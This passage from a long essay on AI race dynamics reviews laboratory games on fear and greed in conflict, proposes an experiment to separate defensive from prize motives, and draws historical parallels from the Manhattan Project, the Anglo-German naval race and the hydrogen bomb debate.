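Experimenters can vary greed and fear, in the psychologists' sense, separately in the prisoner's dilemma because the two depend on different payoffs. In the AI version given earlier, cutting the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to −2 doubles fear without changing greed. Raising the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 6 triples greed and leaves fear as it was.

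*Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 2001) compared four one-shot games of this kind and found that fear and greed both helped predict what people did. People were also more likely to cooperate if they had reached the best joint outcome in an earlier coordination game. *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas* (Mantilla, 2012) used three games and found that fear reduced cooperation considerably more than greed did, even when people kept the same partner and could learn how that partner behaved.

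Fear has not always had an effect. The sociologist Brent Simpson tested whether men defect out of greed and women out of fear, and found support only for the part about greed. *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* suggests that Simpson's "fear" game may not have frightened players, because their partners had no reason to exploit them. In a new game where partners did have a reason, the results supported the part about fear too. A large L may therefore have little effect unless the rival seems to have a W.

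### Attacking with nothing to win

Some people attack a rival who has nothing to gain by attacking them. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) gave two players 1,500 yen and a button each. If neither pressed it within 60 seconds, both kept their money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, made the other player lose 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. The attacker received none of the 1,000 yen, so pressing made sense only as self-defence or spite.

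When both players had a working button, nearly half pressed it. When only one player had a working button, and so had nothing to fear from the other, just 1 in 26 did. Fear clearly drove behaviour more than spite in this game, but the game offered no prize, so we can't use it to compare fear with ambition.

Later experiments changed the payoffs. The fifth column below is calculated from them, assuming that each player has an even chance of being first if both press.

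| Experiment | Starting money | Cost of attacking | Loss if attacked | Attacking pays if the rival's chance of attacking is above | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 1,500 yen | 100 | 1,000 | 18% | 50% and 30% in two studies |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 500 yen | 100 | 400 | 40% | About 40% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 yen | 100 | 500 | 33% | 19% |

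In the 2013 experiment, enough people attacked to justify the fear of being attacked, so anyone who guessed the true rate did better by pressing the button. The 176 Japanese students in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) had less to lose, and fewer of them attacked. Those who did could expect to end up with about 40 yen less than if they had not pressed the button. The paper suggests that people attack more when they have more to lose, as a larger L would imply, but none of these studies varied the loss within a single experiment.

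*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) added an arms race. It paired 228 Australian students for 13 rounds in which each could earn money, buy one "rocket" per round for a dollar, and pay $1.50 to strike. A strike by the player with more rockets wiped out the other player's past earnings and 90 percent of their later earnings, but gave the striker none of that money. If they had the same number of rockets, a strike ruined both.

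| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs with a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Level start, rockets visible | 29 | 13 (45%) |
| Level start, rockets hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Same head start, but the players can trade | 26 | 7 (27%) |

In the first version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs, and in nine of those the leader struck immediately. Hiding the rockets made strikes rarer because nobody could be sure of surviving one, but players still spent about as much on rockets. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI firms, by contrast, secrecy made restraint harder.

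Players may have had reasons other than fear to strike. A leader who struck early could stop buying rockets. Three players struck in the last round, when they had nothing left to fear, which looks more like spite.

### Attackers against defenders

Other experiments give one player a prize to win and the other something to protect. *Revisiting the form and function of conflict* (De Dreu and Gross, 2019) describes a contest in which an attacker and a defender start with 10 units each and secretly decide how much to spend on fighting. If the attacker spends more, it takes whatever the defender has left. Otherwise, both keep what they did not spend. For example, if the attacker spends 6 and the defender spends 4, the attacker keeps its remaining 4 and takes the defender's remaining 6, so it ends up with 10 and the defender with nothing.

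Across three experiments with 85 attackers and 85 defenders, the defenders spent more on average and survived 66 percent of the contests. They fought more often than the attackers, but both sides spent about the same amount when they fought. De Dreu and Gross connect this with loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

Defenders might also spend more for purely strategic reasons. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, show that a defender can outspend an attacker in equilibrium, so it is better to compare each side's spending with what game theory predicts for that side. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues made this comparison in *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, with 276 people in teams of three. Each person had 20 units. In equilibrium, attackers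 would contribute about 10.2 on average and defenders 9.8, but attackers actually contributed about 7.7 and defenders about 10.6. Attacking teams won 22.5 percent of the time instead of the predicted 32.5 percent.

Most of the gap comes from weak attack rather than unusually strong defence, and poor teamwork partly explains why attackers failed. When team members could punish each other for contributing too little, attackers contributed more but won no more often. When attackers decided one after another and could see what their teammates had done, they won 35 percent of the time, up from 20 percent.

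The difference between the motives almost disappeared in a much larger sample. In *Conflict misperceptions between citizens and foreigners across the globe*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2022) ran individual contests with 12,863 people in 51 countries, each of whom played both roles. On average, participants spent 5.44 units out of 10 on defence and 5.36 on attack. Rational players would have spent about 3, so people overspent heavily on both. Defence was the stronger motive, as in the other contests, but only by about 1 percent.

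Players knew only their opponent's country, and they also spent more on defence against people from countries that were in fact less competitive. They were especially wary of people from rich countries and countries that had often been in international conflicts, but neither trait reliably predicted how much people attacked.

### An AI race between online players

Unlike these games, the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) involves giving up safety for speed. Two online players each took the role of a company developing a technology. In every round, they chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

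The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Each round also paid slightly more for an Unsafe move than for a Safe one. Against a Safe rival, an Unsafe move earned 2.4 units and a Safe move earned 1. Against an Unsafe rival, the payoffs were 2 and 0.6.

Playing Unsafe also created a risk that the winner, or either player in a tie, would suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. This risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a player who had made only Unsafe moves, and half that for a player who had made half their moves Unsafe. The temptation to play Unsafe was still strong. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, for example, a player whose rival always played Safe could win the whole prize instead of half of it by making a single Unsafe move, with a less than 7 percent risk of a setback.

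Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs. Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers registered two main predictions in advance. They expected players to be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and they expected people who accepted more risk in a choice between gambles to play Unsafe more often. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose Unsafe significantly more often than the others.

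The clearest other pattern was that players tended to follow their rival. In the simpler analyses, the odds of an Unsafe move were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. In the two fullest analyses, the odds were nearly twice as high after a rival's Unsafe move for players who had just played Safe themselves. People who started with an Unsafe move also tended to make more of them later, though this pattern was weaker.

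The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and leaders were slightly more likely to choose it again. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, the rival's last move and race position both narrowly missed significance.

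Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the pattern to "fear of falling behind". That is an interpretation, since no player could dominate the other or take their earnings, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. A player got 50 units more for winning than for tying, and 50 fewer for losing, so W and L were equal in every race and we can't tell from the results which mattered more. Someone who copied a rival's Unsafe move might have been protecting a half share of the prize, trying to win all of it, or retaliating.

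The researchers also simulated a population that imitates successful strategies. When success strongly influenced which strategies players imitated, always playing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The simulation matched the experiment most closely when success had very little influence on imitation. Copying a rival can be a successful strategy in the simulation, but this doesn't show why the players in the experiment did it.

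### What experts do in simulated races

Experts have also acted out AI races in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, in which players take the parts of governments and AI companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games. They concluded that AI races were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust.

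Such role-playing games include details that a button-pressing experiment leaves out, such as cybersecurity and conflicts between companies and their governments. But the conclusions come from facilitators' observations, not from a controlled comparison between players assigned a prize motive and players assigned a defensive one. An expert playing China's government may also be acting out their beliefs about China rather than doing what they would do if they had its responsibilities.

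### Can students stand in for states and companies?

Governments and companies make decisions in groups, which might be calmer or more aggressive than individuals. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016), teams of three students had five minutes to discuss whether to press the button in the pre-emptive strike game. Teams facing other teams attacked about as often as individuals facing individuals. Teams facing a lone individual attacked about twice as often, which the researchers had not expected. A short discussion did not remove the fear, though five minutes of discussion among students is very different from months of advice from an intelligence service.

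The results also depend on who plays. In *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, 30 percent of the men attacked, compared with 5 percent of the women. Simunovic and colleagues had found no significant difference between men and women.

Attackers did badly in the laboratory contests, and challengers have also done badly in real military disputes. De Dreu and Gross looked at almost 1,500 disputes in which one state wanted to change the status quo and another wanted to keep it, and found that only 25 percent ended in the challenger's favour. But a state can defend itself successfully because of its terrain or its allies, so these results are weak evidence about motives.

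In their survey of 51 countries, Romano and colleagues found no link between how often a country had been in international conflicts and how aggressively its citizens played. If citizens' choices do not reflect their own government's record, an experiment with Americans and Chinese people would be a poor guide to how the American and Chinese governments would act.

The experiments are therefore more useful for showing that fear can lead people to take risks than for estimating how often it would lead a state or company to do so. They also leave out the shared disaster central to models of AI races; in the online race, a player who cuts corners endangers only their own winnings.

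### An experiment that would separate the motives

A direct test would keep the difference between winning and losing constant and change only the split between prize and threat. Pairs of players could follow the rules of Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, each starting with 100 units and both losing everything if the winner's technology failed. In a prize-only group, the winner would gain 80 units. In a threat-only group, the loser would lose 80. In a mixed group, the winner would gain 40 and the loser would lose 40.

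With random capabilities between 0 and 1, the model predicts no risk of disaster for the prize-only group, a 12.5 percent risk for the mixed group and a 37.5 percent risk for the threat-only group, as calculated earlier. If players thought only about beating their rival, all three groups would take the same risks.

Loss aversion could produce a similar result. Experimenters could check for it by starting some threat-only players with 20 units and giving them 80 more unless their rival won. Their final payoffs would be the same, but the threat would look like a missed gain rather than a loss. If these players were much more careful than the other threat-only players, the description of the payoffs would explain part of the difference.

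Some pairs should match a player who faces only a prize with one who faces only a threat, since people may not fear a rival who has nothing to gain. Telling only half of the players what their rival stands to gain or lose would show how much of their fear comes from guessing at those stakes.

The experimenters could also remove one player before the end of some races, tell the other, and let them either stop or pay a small fee to finish. A threat-only player would have no reason to pay, while a prize-only player could still win 80 units.

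## What happened to the atomic bomb project when the German threat ended?

The Manhattan Project is the clearest case of a race that people entered to stop a rival. Many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 there was good evidence that Germany would not have one in time, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The project continued, testing a bomb in July and supplying the two that American aircraft dropped on Japan in August.

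### Fear of a German bomb

Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard prepared a letter to President Roosevelt, dated August 2, 1939. In it, Einstein noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over (Einstein, 1939). He also asked for a go-between to link the government with the physicists, but the letter did not reach Roosevelt until October (Library of Congress, 2020).

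Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, were more explicit about wanting a bomb for defence. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, quotes their memorandum, which started the British programme. They thought that no shelter could protect many people from such a weapon and that the best reply would be "a counter-threat with a similar bomb", so Britain should start work even if it never meant to attack with one. After the war, Einstein said he "would have done nothing" had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb, as someone with a purely defensive motive would feel.

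The American programme started slowly, spending about $15 million on the bomb in its first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. Fear of Germany peaked in mid-1942, as Wellerstein (2015) recounts in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* That June, Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be "dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no intelligence about German progress and assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but notes that it also helped Compton get more support for his work.

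Germany made the opposite decision at almost the same time. By April 1942, three months before the Americans, its scientists had shown that a reactor could produce more neutrons than it absorbed. But they judged that a bomb would take an immense effort and that nobody else was likely to build one during the war either. They continued small-scale reactor research, while Germany spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project.

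The Americans sped up because they thought the Germans were doing the same, while the Germans eased off partly because they thought the Americans would fail. Better information might not have calmed both sides. Ord thinks some American scientists might have quit if they had known of Germany's decision to ease off, but that Germany would very likely have expanded its programme if it had known about the American one.

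### When did the Allies know?

The Allies learned the truth about the German bomb program gradually. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set up an intelligence group in late 1943, and Britain had a spy inside Germany. The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, later followed the invading armies to seize documents and materials and question German physicists.

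| Date | What the Allies concluded or said |
|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German programme is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | Groves agrees that a German bomb is unlikely, but will not accept this as final |
| February 1944 | Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, tells members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy" |
| June 1944 | Stimson tells some of them that the project "had been in a serious race with Germany" |
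| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, concludes that Germany has no bomb and is not likely to get one in a reasonable time |
| Spring 1945 | The Allies seize the remaining German materials and scientists, which finally convinces Groves |

Goudsmit later wrote that Alsos had found "irrefutable documentary evidence" at Strasbourg in November 1944 (quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). At the time, he was less certain and wanted further investigations to confirm it.

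Groves argued that reports of German uranium supplies, and of German scientists' early interest in a bomb, had to be explained away before he could disregard the threat. The build-or-pause game predicts this caution in someone who fears a rival greatly and sees almost no danger in building. Suppose a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and building carries a three in a million risk of disaster. A pure defender should then build if it sees more than about a six in a million chance that its rival is building. The game leaves out the cost of the project, but no intelligence service could have made Groves anywhere near that certain that Germany was not building a bomb.

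A purely defensive motive could therefore explain why the project continued until the spring of 1945. Groves also had an interest in prolonging the doubt about a German bomb, since the possibility of one could justify almost anything he wanted to do.

### Plans to use the bomb on Japan

Officials were considering targets other than Germany long before they stopped fearing it. On May 5, 1943, the committee overseeing the project favoured using the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, an island base in the Pacific. The committee thought that if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese "would not be so apt to secure knowledge from it" as the Germans, according to a summary quoted by the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER). Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the government's wartime research, decided not to tell the scientists about the discussion. When Arjun Makhijani interviewed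 several of them in 1995 for IEER's *Always the target*, they still did not know about it.

Makhijani may read too much into the meeting in treating it as a decision to spare Germany, since the bomb under discussion might not work and was still two years away. In *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* (Foreign Affairs, 1995), the historian Barton Bernstein writes that the United States would undoubtedly have used the bomb against Germany if it had been ready much sooner. Makhijani also reports that in August 1943 the committee still thought Germany might produce a usable bomb first if the war dragged on.

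Officials had never planned to keep the bomb purely as a deterrent. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed it, recalled in 1954 that "we always assumed if they were needed, they would be used", according to the Center of Military History's *Decision To Use the Atomic Bomb*. In *Four Days in May*, the historian Sean Malloy finds no evidence that any senior American official ever considered whether to use the bomb, as opposed to how, where and when.

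Many of the scientists were close to being pure defenders, motivated mainly by fear of Germany. Their superiors shared that fear but also had a prize motive, an interest in the powerful new weapon itself, so they already had a reason to continue when the fear faded.

### The scientist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, was the only scientist there to leave when the German threat faded. He explained why in a 1985 memoir, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has excerpted as *Rotblat Account*. At a dinner in March 1944, he heard Groves say that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat was shocked but stayed. Late that year he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and with that, he wrote, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed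 for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat had difficulty leaving the project. Intelligence officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that they had made up some of the conversations in it, and their chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. His colleagues heard instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so any who shared his doubts did not learn that he had acted on them.

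Rotblat wrote this account forty years later, and his biographer Andrew Brown has discussed other factors that may have contributed to his departure. Still, his choice shows that someone working on the bomb for defensive reasons could take the end of the German threat as a reason to stop. His leaving made little difference to the project.

### Why almost everyone else stayed

Rotblat asked other scientists why they had not left. Most often, they said they were curious whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others thought using the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that all these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

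None of these reasons depended on Germany. Curiosity and careers became stronger motives as the test approached, because people had worked on the project for years and were about to see the result.

The money already spent also gave officials reasons to continue. According to Ord, the gaseous diffusion plant, which separated the kind of uranium needed for a bomb, accounted for 27 percent of the project's budget. Of that money, 89 percent went to building the plant and 11 percent to running it. By 1945 the government had paid for most of what it needed, so stopping would have saved relatively little. Officials would also have had to explain to Congress why they had secretly spent so much on a weapon they didn't finish.

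A smaller defensive project shows that stopping can be easier before anyone has built much. In late 1942, American scientists began to worry that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material from a reactor. By mid-1943, some of them were working out how to do the same, including which isotopes the body would absorb best. They stopped after further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to try it. At that point, they had no factories to abandon and no weapon that was nearly ready.

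Officials' most important reason to continue was probably the war with Japan. Hardly anyone feared a Japanese atomic bomb, so this was not a defensive motive in the sense used here. The United States wanted the advantage of having its own bomb, and that advantage belongs in W even if the aim was to save lives. Bush saw the difference in June 1943, when he told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany.

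The Soviet Union gave officials another reason to continue the project. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on the bomb, believed that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviets in the factories needed to make one, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. It is hard to say whether wanting to preserve this lead was defensive. In Rotblat's memoir, Groves wants to "subdue" the Soviets, which sounds like ambition. A writer who had heard the story from Rotblat reported in The New York Review of Books that Groves wanted to keep the Russians "in check", which could be defensive. Rotblat admitted he did not remember the exact words. The same rivalry later contributed to the decision to build the hydrogen bomb.

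One case is not enough to tell which of these reasons mattered most, because they all favored finishing the bomb. If Japan had surrendered before Germany, the project might have slowed down, or the Soviet Union might have been reason enough to finish it. Germany never offered to stop if the United States did, so the case offers little evidence about whether defenders would keep a verified agreement. Officials are also more willing to finish any weapon that might help during a world war. OpenAI's move from worrying about Google to defending America's lead happened in peacetime, so it is only a loose parallel.

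The project's history shows that starting with a defensive motive does not guarantee stopping later. Ord still considers the decision to start the project a reasonable response to what people knew at the time, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) cautions that not every sprint for a new military technology is mistaken.

### Trying to stop short of using the bomb

Some scientists who had wanted a bomb as a deterrent tried to prevent a surprise attack on Japan. In June 1945, a committee led by the physicist James Franck at the Chicago laboratory proposed demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited area first. The Franck Report argued that using the bomb without warning could start an arms race and make international control harder.

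Oppenheimer, Compton and two other physicists who advised the Interim Committee disagreed. They concluded that no technical demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, and the committee accepted their view on June 21, according to the official history published by the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. The committee also objected that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would make a later attack less of a shock.

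In July, Szilard and about 70 other scientists petitioned President Truman to give Japan an informed chance to surrender before he used the bomb, and to weigh the risk of an arms race. Wellerstein argues that Szilard's early enthusiasm and later opposition were consistent. Szilard had wanted a deterrent, and the government now had a different goal.

But the scientists had already lost most of their influence. In 1942 the project could hardly have succeeded without them, and fear of Germany gave them a strong reason to help. By the summer of 1945 they were less afraid, but they had already solved the main problems. Neither the Franck Report nor the petition asked the government to stop making bombs.

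### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If this released enough heat to fuse more nuclei, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe checked the idea and found it "just incredibly unlikely", he said in an interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

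The fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret report in 1946, the year after the first test. They defined a safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

A fire dies out if the safety factor is above 1. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, so the report used deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Even so, the factor never fell below about 1.6.

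That margin applied only at temperatures above 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the energy from completely splitting more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, while the first test bomb contained about 6 kilograms. Measurements in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses even less readily than assumed in the report.

The scientists therefore relied on a physical safety margin rather than accepting a small chance of catastrophe. Compton's supposed limit of three in a million on the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. Bethe said that she had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that many of her quotations closely match Compton's own 1956 book, so it is unclear how much of her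 interview with him took place. The figure is also uncertain, since Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

Fear of Germany helps explain why the work did not pause in 1942. According to Nautilus, Compton and Oppenheimer felt they had to press ahead while others worked out the risk. But that fear cannot explain why the test went ahead on July 16, 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. By then most of the physicists considered the question of risk settled, and Bethe worried only that the bomb would fizzle.

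Ord is less comfortable with their confidence. Because of wartime secrecy, no outsiders checked the calculations, and the scientists who did check them wanted the bomb to work. In 1954, American weapons scientists with much more experience predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 5 megatons. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing, and the explosion was three times as large as they predicted. The end of the German threat did not lead anyone to reopen the atmospheric question before the 1945 test. But measuring the fusion rate would have meant a long delay, because it required an accelerator that Oak Ridge National Laboratory did not build until the early 1950s.

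German leaders heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and got no clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea, but according to Nautilus, Germany made no serious effort to build a bomb because of doubts about finishing in time.

### Accidents after the race

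Two Los Alamos physicists died from radiation accidents after the war with Germany ended. On August 21, 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to see how close it came to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick onto the core, and the radiation killed him within a month. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same core, using only a screwdriver to hold two halves of a metal shell apart. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

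Neither man was racing Germany, and Slotin's accident happened after the war had ended. People may have become used to shortcuts during the project and kept taking them after the emergency had passed, but two accidents are too few to distinguish this from ordinary carelessness.

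## Did defensive motives calm or speed up other arms races?

The Manhattan Project is a poor test of how a rival reacts to a defensive racer, because Germany was hardly racing back. Four other arms races are more useful because in each, one side armed mainly out of fear and the other had years to respond.

| Race | What the fearful side feared | Was it right? | How the rival responded |
|---|---|---|---|
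| Battleships, 1898–1912 | Britain feared losing control of the sea to Germany | Mostly | Built faster, then put its army first |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950 | The United States feared that only the Soviet Union would have one | Partly | Sped up work it had already begun |
| Missile gap, 1957–1961 | The United States feared a large Soviet lead in missiles | No | Built many more missiles later in the 1960s |
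| Biological weapons after 1972 | Soviet officials feared a secret American programme | No | Had already destroyed its weapons |

### Britain outbuilds Germany

Germany opened the naval race with laws in 1898 and 1900 that committed it to a large fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, wanted two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three of Britain's, which would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. He also expected the fleet to force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power, as the historian Dirk Bönker explains in 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). So Germany wanted both to defend itself and to gain power, while Britain, which already controlled the sea, had almost purely defensive motives.

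In 1889 Britain announced that its navy would match those of any two other countries combined. Military Strategy Magazine describes this policy as an attempt to deter rivals from competing at all, but Germany started competing nine years later.

Britain then made its own lead easier to challenge. In 1904 it had 39 battleships finished or under construction and Germany had 24, according to *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (Brose, 2014). Two years later Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which was about 50% heavier and three knots faster than those ships and carried ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four. It made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's. Germany had to respond or fall far behind, but it could also hope to catch up, since Britain's lead in older ships now mattered little.

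In 1906 Germany decided to build three large ships a year, and in 1908 it raised this to four. By 1909 many people in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster, while Germans feared a surprise attack by the British fleet. The British suspicion was largely mistaken, although Britain was right that Tirpitz had designed the German fleet with Britain in mind. The British government responded with a massive building programme and new taxes. Germany struggled to raise taxes and had to borrow the money for half of its new battleships.

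By 1914 Britain had 45 of the new ships in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Brose counts only 37 for Britain but still considers its lead commanding.

Winston Churchill, who took charge of the navy in 1911, turned the British response into a rule. Britain would build two ships for every one Germany added to its existing programme, and would build fewer if Germany did. Each extra German ship would leave Germany one ship further behind. According to Maurer (2014), Churchill hoped this would convince German leaders that competing was pointless.

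Germany shifted resources from its navy to its army. Its shipbuilding budgets fell 15 percent after 1911, while army spending rose from £46.9 million in 1911 to £78.3 million in 1913. This is the best evidence in the four cases that a defender can calm a race by winning it.

But the German army had its own reasons for wanting the money. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Analyzing Germany's Downfall* (2018) notes that British scholars usually treat the shift as an admission of defeat at sea, whereas the German General Staff saw the navy as a drain on men and money and never included it in its war plans. A crisis over Morocco in 1911 and wars in the Balkans from 1912 made a land war seem more likely. British shipbuilding probably strengthened the army's case, because German critics of the navy pointed to Britain's greater wealth. It is hard to say whether the army would have won the argument without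 the British buildup.

Some historians doubt that Germany drove British shipbuilding. They argue that the Royal Navy worried more about France and Russia, which had invested heavily in armoured cruisers that could attack British trade. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?* (2016) rejects this view. Bönker dates Britain's shift of focus to Germany to after 1906, by which time Japan had destroyed much of the Russian fleet and Britain had settled its main disputes with France. On that timing, the large British programme of 1909 was a response to Germany, even if earlier ones were not.

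The race made ships more dangerous for their own crews but did little to make them more dangerous to anyone else. Britain's new battle cruisers had less armour than battleships so that they could exceed 25 knots, and admirals later planned to use them in the battle line, which their designers had not intended.

### Why counting ships did not produce a deal

Each government could see roughly how many ships the other was building. They still failed to agree on limits, because they disagreed about what Germany should get in return.

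In 1909 Germany offered to build warships more slowly if Britain first promised to stay neutral in any war on the continent. Britain refused because Germany might then defeat France and Russia. Britain also wanted Germany to slow down before they discussed politics. The talks ended in 1912 without a deal.

Churchill then proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain would cancel five large ships if Germany cancelled the three it planned for 1913. The Kaiser replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. Churchill made similar offers twice more in 1913, and calculated that the last would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

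Historians disagree about Churchill's sincerity. Maurer thinks he meant the offers seriously, and the German ambassador in London thought so too, while Bönker dismisses the talk of holidays as propaganda. Either way, German leaders had reason to refuse, because a pause would have preserved Britain's lead. Chinese commentators made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposal to slow AI development only as far as America's lead allowed.

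### A calmer race at sea and a war on land

Germany and Britain were at war two years after the talks ended. Bönker argues that losing the naval race added to German leaders' panic about their country's place in the world, and that this panic made their gamble in July 1914 possible, though he does not think the race caused the decision for war. In October 1913 Tirpitz worried that his whole fleet policy might have been in vain, and his biographer Patrick Kelly reads him as adding that Germany might have to take its chances in a war.

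The growth of Russia's army did more to bring about war. Russia was rebuilding after its defeat by Japan in 1905, and had been too weak to resist German pressure over Bosnia in 1909. In June 1914 it adopted a plan to increase its peacetime army by 45 percent, to 1,885,000 men, by 1917. That month Helmuth von Moltke, the head of the German General Staff, said that Germany was ready for war and "the sooner, the better for us". The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, later admitted that the war had been preventive in a way, because the generals had told him that Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

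Britain and Russia could both describe their build-ups as defensive. By 1914, Britain already had its lead, so Germany could not prevent it by attacking early. Russia, however, had announced a build-up that would not be complete for three years, which gave Germany a reason to fight before then. A defensive build-up may therefore be most dangerous before it is finished.

### The advice against a hydrogen bomb

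In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. American officials then debated whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the atomic bombs of the time. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, led by Robert Oppenheimer. The committee thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but no member supported making that effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

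Six of the members wanted the United States to promise never to build the bomb, whatever the Soviet Union did. They gave three main reasons:

- The danger to mankind outweighed any military advantage, because the bomb's power had no upper limit.
- Building one would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own.
- If the Soviet Union attacked with a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

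The third reason is, in effect, that L was small. The committee was not opposed to nuclear weapons, and in the same report it recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use.

The other two members present, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet reply. They proposed that countries pledge together not to develop the bomb. They argued that even without inspectors, the United States would very probably detect a test by another country, and that it had enough atomic bombs to retaliate if anyone cheated. This comes close to the mutual pause in the build-or-pause game, with a way of checking that the rival had stopped.

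The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) thought L was very large. They wrote in November that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. Lewis Strauss, a member of the commission, argued similarly in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that it was unwise for a country to give up a weapon on its own when its enemy could be expected to have it. His objection applies to the majority's promise but not to the joint pledge Fermi and Rabi suggested.

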